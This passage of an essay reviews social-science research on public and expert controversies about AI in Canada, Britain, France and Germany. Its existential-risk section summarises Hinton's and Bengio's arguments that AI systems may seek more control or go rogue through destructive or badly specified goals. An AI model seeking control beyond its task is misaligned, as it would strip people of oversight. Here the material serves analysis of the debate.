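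Much of the strategy fits the team's description of Canadian policy. Of its 11 listed outcomes, one concerns protection from harm and none is a general AI act. Most of the others concern training, jobs, adoption and computing. The government also plans to transform public services with AI and to act as an "anchor customer" for Canadian firms, so the rules for government use of AI matter more than they did in 2024. National pride is also still present in the strategy. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are usually called the godfathers of AI, but the strategy names Richard Sutton, who works in Alberta, as the third instead of LeCun.

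Low trust in AI worries both the government and its critics. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI in a survey cited in the strategy. Ministers see this mainly as an obstacle to adoption that training and safeguards can overcome. McKelvey and Redden had attributed low trust to poor consultation and weak oversight. The ranking is consistent with both views, and people may also have good reasons to distrust AI that have little to do with how Ottawa consulted them.

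### Nineteen researchers

The third Canadian report, *Sciences et dissonances*, is about how researchers understand AI. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues invited 89 specialists from the social sciences and from science and engineering, and interviewed 19 of them by video in the summer of 2023. Each interview lasted one to three hours.

About 63% came from science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Nearly 45% were women, and a similar share spoke French. Nine worked in Quebec, four in Ontario, three in Alberta, two in British Columbia and one in the Maritimes. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues consider this fairly close to the make-up of Canada's AI experts, but a group that is similar in sex, language and province may still hold different opinions. Surprisingly few people from Mila and the Vector Institute replied. The team suspected that those who took part were already worried or dissatisfied,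 while researchers who benefited from the funding system were less eager to discuss it.

The interviews are therefore good evidence of what critical researchers think and why. They are poor evidence of how many Canadian researchers agree.

### A word that attracts money

When asked an open question about the main controversies in AI, several interviewees named the lack of an agreed definition. One said that AI was engineering, not science. Another called the term a "useless waste of time" because it could stand for so many things. A third thought it was a brilliant media term because it interested wealthy people and organisations that could pay for research.

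This interpretative flexibility among specialists has practical uses. A company can present its old predictive statistics as AI, and a funder can read its own hopes into a proposal. But it causes problems later, when someone has to explain what the system does. One interviewee described how hard it was to justify a neural network to a legal department when nobody could explain its results.

Interviewees disagreed about how much explanation people need. One pointed out that most drivers couldn't explain how their cars work. Another would accept an opaque model if it performed one small step that had been tested. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues reply that small errors can accumulate when many such steps are linked. This is a good objection to testing each step alone, but testing the whole chain can address it.

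### Dependence on large-scale computing

Chartier-Edwards and colleagues call the drive to improve AI by making models larger "upscaling". They treat Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) as its manifesto. Sutton concluded in the essay that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", which they read as a promise that larger models will perform better. Sutton made the narrower claim that, over time, general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods that have researchers' own knowledge of a subject built into them.

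The growing scale of AI models had limited what universities could do. A University of Toronto course in which students were to train speech recognition models had to be cancelled because the lecturer could not get enough graphics processors for even one student to complete more than one training run. Researchers could adapt a model that a company had already trained, which requires far less computing, but the company would already have made the important decisions. One interviewee also feared that companies would stop sharing their best models.

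Funding was a smaller problem for some. One interviewee said that Canada was by far the easiest place to get research money, compared with the United States, Britain and the European Union. Another described bitterness in British Columbia over how much money went to Mila and the Vector Institute. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues also note that nearly everyone blamed American technology companies for the pressure to scale up, but most of these critics worked with them anyway.

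The interviewees gave their opinions of language models a few months after GPT-4's release. One said such systems had no understanding and were not yet capable of logical inference. Another expected improvements to level off and thought a further hundredfold increase in parameters and data would require more resources than the Earth has.

Models have since gone well beyond those expectations. As early as July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The claim that models can't draw logical inferences no longer holds, though people can still argue about whether a model understands what it proves. The interviewees' complaints about energy use and the concentration of computing power did not depend on those expectations.

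### Hype, disinformation and regulation

Like the team's newspaper study, interviewees blamed journalists for much of the hype. One interviewee said that the word "magic" could replace "AI" in almost every media discussion of AI. But researchers also described their own part in the hype. Grants reward confident promises, and an academic who says that a technique "could" transform medicine is less accountable for the result than a company selling it. Another interviewee complained that students celebrated a 0.1% improvement on a benchmark without checking whether it was an accident.

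Disinformation was one of the few subjects on which nearly all the interviewees agreed, at least on the surface. They worried about people using generative AI to deceive and about chatbots misleading users by accident. They feared systems that worked badly much more than systems that were too intelligent. That fear has held up better than the forecast of a plateau, since chatbots still sometimes invent answers.

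On regulation, the interviewees overwhelmingly thought that government agencies knew too little about AI. They wanted computer scientists and social scientists involved at every stage. They disagreed about whether to consult the public. Some saw no point in consulting people without expertise, while many others wanted a broad range of voices, partly to protect already marginalised groups.

Even cooperation between disciplines was more popular in principle than in practice. One social scientist said that engineers expected social scientists to help get a technology accepted. This is translation in the sense used in science and technology studies (STS), because the engineers recast social research as a service to their own project. A social scientist who joins on those terms can suggest how to introduce a system but has little chance to question whether anyone needs it.

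### Existential risk

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio signed it. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues also name Hinton as a signatory, but he did not sign it. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

Most interviewees thought the emphasis on existential risk exaggerated the danger and drew attention away from documented harms. They pointed out that work had long been automated and that armies had used AI for years. Some suspected a financial motive, since people who frighten the public about AI can then offer to make it safe. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues note that 22 days after Bengio backed the pause, Quebec gave Mila C$21 million for socially beneficial AI. The timing proves little, because a government would rarely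 arrange a grant of that size in three weeks.

Questioning Hinton's and Bengio's motives doesn't rebut the arguments they had made. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said that digital systems might learn better than brains, because many copies of a model can learn from different data and share what they learn almost at once, which people can't do. He also argued that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to seek more control, because control helps with most goals.

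In *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023), Bengio argued that if the brain is a biological machine, engineers should eventually be able to match its abilities, and computers would then have advantages in speed and memory. He wrote that such a system could cause a catastrophe if someone gave it a destructive goal or if its designers specified a harmless goal badly. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues added that companies were racing to build autonomous systems before anyone knew how to make them reliably safe. They also discussed social injustice and other present harms.

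The interviewees' point about priorities is stronger, since money and political attention are limited. Their objection that a moratorium would protect the leading companies is less convincing, because the proposed pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. It would have held back the leaders and given others time to catch up. For the same reason, it is hard to accept the view of Chartier-Edwards and colleagues that Hinton's and Bengio's solutions simply encourage larger models.

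Much of the dispute was about how capable AI would become. Events since 2023 have supported Hinton and Bengio on this, although greater ability does not by itself show that people will lose control. The sample is also weakest on this question, because few people replied from Mila, which Bengio led, or from the Vector Institute, where Hinton was the best-known scientist. Colleagues at those two institutes were the most likely to share their concern.

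### The chair on French-language AI

Since 2024 Roberge has worked on culture, a subject that *Northern Lights and Silicon Dreams* had found missing from federal policy. He and Destiny Tchehouali, of the Université du Québec à Montréal, hold a Quebec research chair on French-language AI and digital technologies. Madoyan (2024), in *Jonathan Roberge to Head Research Chair in French-language AI and Digital Technologies*, reports funding of C$1.88 million over five years. The chair involves nearly ten researchers and some 40 collaborators, and its partners include the médialab at Sciences Po, which led the French part of Shaping AI.

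The chair's central concept is discoverability, the chance that people come across something online without looking for it. A Quebec singer's album may be available on a streaming service but still reach few listeners if the service mostly recommends songs in English. Generative AI adds to the problem because models learn from existing material, much of it in English. Roberge and Tchehouali want to study such biases, improve digital literacy and support French-speaking creators.

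In May 2025 the chair held its first Cultur'IA forum, just before a conference of culture ministers from French-speaking countries. Nearly 80 people discussed recommendation algorithms, the representation of French-speaking cultures in AI, and intellectual property. The forum was also meant to persuade governments to adopt ethical and inclusive rules for digital technology.

The chair involves public money for AI, a Quebec institution and talk of sovereignty, all of which Roberge's team had examined critically elsewhere. Madoyan even presents the chair's field as strategic if Quebec wants to become a major player in AI. The chair's purpose differs from that of Element AI's backers, since it is supposed to find out whom the technology leaves out. But Roberge is now also an advocate, with a stake in the conclusion that French needs support.

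According to INRS's *A Promising First Cultural Forum on AI in the Francophonie* (2025), the chair's first reported result is that international platforms increasingly marginalise French-language material and that automated recommendations underrepresent it. The announcement gives no figures. To establish underrepresentation, researchers would need to compare the share of French works in recommendations with their share in the catalogue and with what French-speaking users choose for themselves. They would need to make the same comparison at two or more dates to show that marginalisation is increasing.

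## Comparing four countries before and after generative AI (2021 to 2026)

The Canadian team mostly studied what newspapers, officials and scientists were already saying. Noortje Marres and her colleagues at the University of Warwick saw that if promotional talk dominates public discussion, researchers who describe that discussion faithfully will miss whatever the promoters left out. The Warwick team therefore developed controversy elicitation, in which researchers ask a broad group of experts to name, select and evaluate controversies, including ones the press has overlooked.

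### The questionnaire

In autumn 2021 the team invited UK-based experts in AI and society to name the most important controversies of the previous ten years. It defined an expert as anyone with experience of the issue and a commitment to genuine debate, so activists, civil servants and artists qualified alongside computer scientists.

Shaping AI's *Shifting AI controversies* (2023) reports that respondents, who answered a year before ChatGPT's release, mentioned facial recognition most often. Corporate research culture and bias in data and machines were also prominent. Respondents named systems such as Amazon's hiring engine and the language model GPT, and one person, Timnit Gebru, who had lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Many complaints were about how companies build AI, including by taking data without consent, exploiting workers and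 controlling research.

To choose cases for closer study, the team counted the research publications, including investigative journalism and think tank reports, that respondents had suggested for each controversy. Shaping AI's *Mapping English-Language AI Research Controversies on Twitter, 2022* lists six controversies that qualified, including facial recognition. But the workshop that followed covered only five, and the closest of these to facial recognition was a dispute over software that predicted sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Counting publications favoured disputes centred on a paper, which helps explain why the final five look like arguments among researchers.

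### Arguments on Twitter

Between January and June 2022, the team collected English-language tweets that contained chosen terms or linked to the key publications. It measured the width and depth of each conversation. Width is the largest number of replies that branch off from the opening tweet, and depth is the length of the longest chain of replies. A conversation is wide and shallow if 40 people answer a tweet and nobody answers them, and narrow and deep if two people argue for 15 turns.

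The table combines the Twitter results with the workshop's judgement of how easily someone could solve each problem.

| Dispute | Main topics on Twitter | Prominent participants | Conversations | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, which scores US defendants' risk of reoffending | Bias, racism, transparency | Media, activists | Broadest | Easy and hard |
| DeepMind's use of patient data from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) | Data protection, consent, trust | Activists, professions | Broad and deep | Easy and hard |
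| Predicting sexual orientation from faces | Harm, validity, pseudo-science | Researchers, activists | Deep and broad | Hard |
| Deep learning as a route to human-level AI | Human and machine learning, limits of deep learning | Technology industry, researchers | Broad and deep | Mostly easy |
| Large language models | Corporate research culture, women in technology, environment | Technology industry, researchers | Deepest | Hard |

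The participants came from different fields, but nearly all had direct knowledge of AI or its effects. Policymakers, lawyers and doctors were prominent only in the NHS dispute. Some of this narrowness comes from the search method, because the people who link to research papers are mostly those who read them.

### Cardboard and plasticine

On 10 March 2023, about 35 of the people who had answered the questionnaire met in London. They came from universities and from organisations such as Amnesty, the government's Office for AI, the drug company AstraZeneca and the Serpentine Galleries. *The Shape-Shifter* (Gobbo, Marres and colleagues, 2026) describes what they did there.

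Groups of five to seven people each took one dispute, having received a dossier on it a week earlier. They judged it on five scales:

- relevance, from minor issue to major harm
- participation, from experts to the public
- situatedness, from local to global
- power, from few people to many
- solvability, from easy to hard

Each person cut a strip of cardboard to a length that matched their judgement, wrote a reason on it and stacked it on a nail. The group then negotiated a shared answer and cut a thicker strip for it. Finally, they used plasticine to model the kind of dispute they thought society needed.

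All five groups concluded that relatively few actors held power. Their judgements were more informative when they separated the easier problems in a controversy from the harder ones. The NHS group pointed out that the parties had not followed existing rules on data sharing, which is fairly easy to put right. Technology companies' growing control over public data is much harder to address. Similarly, the COMPAS group noted that a technician might see the bias as a matter of fitting the model better, but the inequality behind the large US prison population would remain.

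Participants also criticised the method. One asked the moderator to cut up the participation strip as a comment on who gets excluded. Others bent or notched their strips because a dispute could be both local and global. Gobbo and colleagues reply that the constraints were deliberate and productive, and treat these "hacks" as a form of engagement. That makes the method hard to fault, since both following and breaking the instructions count in its favour. The written reasons are better evidence, but they could have come from an ordinary discussion.

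Participants thought governments should consult the public midway through a dispute, after it has spread beyond specialists but before people's positions have become fixed.

### Facial recognition, from friction to super-controversy

An AI friction is a specific incident in which an AI system in use causes demonstrable harm, trouble or protest. In October 2021, for example, nine schools in North Ayrshire, Scotland, began scanning pupils' faces to take payment for lunch. The data protection regulator made inquiries, and the council suspended the system within days. Parents could take part in this dispute without a theory of AI, by asking why a canteen needed to scan their child's face when a card would do.

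The same questions come up elsewhere. Privacy International's *PI response to inquiry of UK JCHR on human rights and AI* (2025) lists facial recognition in policing, shops, public transport and sports venues, and tools that developers built with pictures scraped from social media. An argument about one camera may start when police stop a passer-by after a false match. It can then grow to include the technical question of whether the software recognises everyone equally well, and structural questions about racial discrimination and the power of the company that holds the pictures. The Warwick team calls a dispute that links all these levels a super-controversy.

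The concept of a super-controversy explains why technical fixes often fail to end such disputes. More accurate software would spare the passer-by, but it would also make surveillance more effective, and some opponents would like it even less. The concept's drawback is that a super-controversy has no obvious end. Workshop participants similarly said that an unsettled controversy spills over into others.

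Britain still has no dedicated law on facial recognition. Other laws do apply to it, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached privacy, data protection and equality law in using the technology. Privacy International therefore overstates its case when it complains that no legal framework or safeguards have applied since observers documented the technology's use in 2017. In December 2025 the Home Office published a consultation on a new legal framework for the police, to which Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026) responded in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*.

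### Germany and France

German policymakers mostly avoided such arguments. In *Situating AI policy* (2024), Liebig, Jobin and colleagues analysed policy documents and interviewed experts. They found that the federal government took up AI late and then built strong institutions around it. As in Canada, officials focused on funding research and supporting industry, and paid much less attention to inequality or discrimination.

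Liebig and colleagues conclude that German policy evades controversy by normalising AI. Policymakers take it for granted that every sector will use AI, and they fit AI questions into existing routines and institutions. Only the first of these clearly avoids an argument. When an established authority handles a complaint about facial recognition, it may settle the dispute, as the North Ayrshire case suggests.

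The French team measured the tone of press coverage, which the Canadian team had not done. *Analyse des récits médiatiques de l'IA* (Crépel, 2023) used 45,608 articles from 281 French sources, published between 2011 and the start of 2021. Four people labelled 2,000 of them as neutral, promising or critical, and a program learned from those labels to sort the rest. It classed 32,447 articles as neutral, 8,900 as promising and 4,261 as critical.

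By the program's count, promises outnumbered criticism by about two to one, but the program was poor at recognising criticism. In a manual check of 200 articles, just over half of those it had labelled critical were mislabelled. The checkers found 48 promising articles and 16 critical ones, a ratio of three to one. It is fairly certain that promises outnumbered criticism, but most articles were neutral, which matters as much as the ratio.

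Tsimpoukis's *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground* examined the French press, X and Facebook from 2012 to 2022. It also found strong influence from technology companies and government, along with dissenting voices and polarisation over facial recognition.

Gourlet, Ricci and Crépel (2024), in *Reclaiming artificial intelligence accounts*, identified four genres of newspaper story about AI, then asked 25 French practitioners who work with AI to describe their own experience of it. They wanted participants to help decide what the problem was, whereas public participation in AI usually means debating its risks or helping to design a system. The practitioners described a wider variety of problems than the newspaper stories did, and tied them to particular jobs and systems. But practitioners are insiders, and their accounts can't replace those of people who have been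 judged or watched by an AI system.

### Deep and wide disputes

Before Shaping AI's four-country comparison, Crépel and Cardon (2022), researchers in the French group, found two kinds of AI criticism in the English-language press. In *Robots vs algorithms*, they distinguished criticism of injustices that algorithms produce from criticism about AI and robots escaping human control. Articles about algorithms tended to concern the present and to mention groups such as women, patients and black defendants. Articles about robots focused more on the future and more often mentioned humankind.

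*A tale of two controversies* (Poletti, Marres and colleagues, 2026) compares expert consultations from the UK, France, Germany and Canada and finds a related contrast. The consultations took place between 2021 and 2023 and asked about the period from 2012 to 2022. Respondents came from communities concerned with AI and society, and those from the UK must have included the 35 or so people who later attended the London workshop. Many answers described frictions around particular uses, such as image recognition or recommendation algorithms, rather than public disagreement among experts, which is the classic meaning of a scientific controversy. Another prominent set of answers concerned generative AI, especially ChatGPT.

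Poletti and colleagues then looked at which topics respondents connected with which frictions. They call a pattern deep when it has a strong link to one topic, and wide when it has weak links to many. For example, if 20 people mention facial recognition and 16 of them connect it with surveillance, the pattern is deep. If 20 others mention ChatGPT and their answers are spread evenly over ten topics, from cheating to jobs, the pattern is wide. They see the arrival of generative AI as a shift from deep to wide controversies.

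These words had a different meaning in the Twitter study, where the deepest conversations were about large language models. The two results are compatible because a few specialists can argue at length about language models while the wider public connects the same technology with almost everything.

The evidence for a historical shift is weaker than the evidence for the contrast. British experts who answered in autumn 2021 could not have mentioned ChatGPT, so the comparison over time partly compares different respondents, and perhaps different countries. A new product has also had little time to cause specific incidents. Generative AI has since led to some deep disputes. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI, and won contractual limits on its use.

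The strike also fits Poletti and colleagues' argument that deep frictions offer better prospects for democratic control because they tend to involve organised communities with a specific, demonstrable stake. The screenwriters had a union and an employer to negotiate with. The residents who opposed Sidewalk Labs in Toronto knew which project they wanted to stop. Wide disputes involve the general public, and it is less clear who may demand what from whom.

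But widespread alarm can make a government act quickly. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that the UK changed its approach to governing AI in response to the perceived crisis that followed the release of generative models in late 2022 and early 2023. In November 2023 the government hosted an international summit on AI safety. The dispute over facial recognition was deep and had active campaigners, yet it took more than eight years for the government to consult on a dedicated law. A fast response isn't necessarily under democratic control, though, because officials can respond to a threat to humanity without giving any particular group a say.

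There is also some tension with the London workshop, where experts worried most about how companies build general-purpose AI. *Shifting AI controversies* contrasted this with regulators' focus on particular uses. A school can remove its cameras without affecting the supplier's data or business model. Disputes over particular uses therefore give people power over AI more broadly only if someone also pursues the supplier, and no study in the project shows how often that happens.

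### Companies and the language of controversy

Shaping AI's final report describes three trends. Economic narratives dominated the early debate. Discussion of AI's effects on society then developed around uses such as facial recognition. Towards the end of the study, as generative AI became prominent, technology companies "began using the language of controversy strategically" and presented themselves as central to AI's role in society, even when the subject was criticism of AI. The project team warns that this could further marginalise activists, journalists and academics.

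This would be a case of translation, in which companies recast the public's worries as a problem they are best equipped to solve. Reporters can then turn to the companies that make AI to explain its dangers.

The claim is plausible, but "strategically" concerns motives, which are hard to establish from public statements. In *Shifting AI controversies*, the UK team cited the pause letter of March 2023 as an example of industry voices dominating the debate, and named Elon Musk. The letter is a poor example of corporate strategy, because a non-profit organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published it to ask the leading companies to stop. Better evidence would come from comparing what companies say about risk in public with what they ask of legislators in private.

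### Who chose the experts?

The researchers decided whom to invite, and the people most likely to reply were those already concerned about AI. Facial recognition's place at the top of the UK list shows what worried these respondents, not necessarily what worried the British public. The interviews with 19 Canadian researchers had a similar weakness.

The team can reply that it deliberately defined expertise broadly and was looking for overlooked problems, which doesn't require a representative sample. One good example is enough to establish that a problem exists. Tsimpoukis's finding about facial recognition in France, which draws on different material, also makes it less likely that the topic was prominent only because of who was invited. But counts and rankings depend on who answered, and so does the claim that debate moved from deep to wide.

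Most workshop participants represented organisations, while pupils, patients and defendants appeared mainly as subjects of the dossiers. AI in the Street, a later project with some of the same researchers, studied residents' everyday encounters with AI. Announcing the findings, the University of Warwick called for local AI observatories and for communities to take an active part in shaping innovation.

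### Does controversy favour experts?

Each of the four national teams contributed an article to a special issue of the journal *Big Data & Society*. According to Human-IST's *New publication and special issue on the controversiality of AI* (2025), the issue's editors, who include Marres and Christian Katzenbach, see controversy as a democratic process but also as a possible limit on participation. They subtitled their introduction "The controversy is not the situation".

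Participants in the London workshop said that people had used technical questions to avoid discussing AI's effects on society. When an argument about COMPAS turns into one about the right statistical measure of fairness, statisticians gain authority at the expense of defendants.

In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, published in the same issue, Suchman (2023) argues that people who dispute whether "AI" is dangerous already accept that AI is a single thing, which helps to attract more investment in the techniques sold under that name. This criticism applies well to wide disputes and to the term "super-controversy", but less to frictions, because the parents in North Ayrshire could object to face scans in a canteen without deciding what AI is.

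### Technical dispute or political anger?

*Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* challenges the idea of elicitation more directly. It draws on the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who argued that people with very different grievances can unite against a common adversary without agreeing on what the dispute is about. The study uses 1,148,092 comments on 4,244 YouTube news videos from the French broadcaster TF1, posted between March 2022 and May 2024, and compares AI with electric vehicles, nuclear technology and climate change.

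Commenters showed little sign of forming a distinct public around AI. They mostly attacked elites and institutions, whose power AI symbolized. According to the study, controversy elicitation would miss much of this because it still expects participants to put their criticism into words and develop a kind of expertise. Someone who thinks the people in charge are using AI against everyone else would have had trouble expressing that on a scale from local to global.

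Marres and her colleagues have a partial answer, since their idea of a super-controversy already includes corporate power, and all five London groups said that few actors held power. The setting also affects what people say. Comments under television news clips encourage brief expressions of anger, while a day spent working with dossiers and scissors encourages considered arguments, so neither shows how most people think about AI.

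American survey evidence gives the objection some support. *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) quotes researchers who surveyed representative samples of Americans. Most opponents of AI said their views wouldn't change even if it proved safe and beneficial, which the researchers interpret as moral conviction. Some respondents may not have believed the premise. Others may accept that a system works but object to who owns it or who decided to use it, and better test results would not address those objections.
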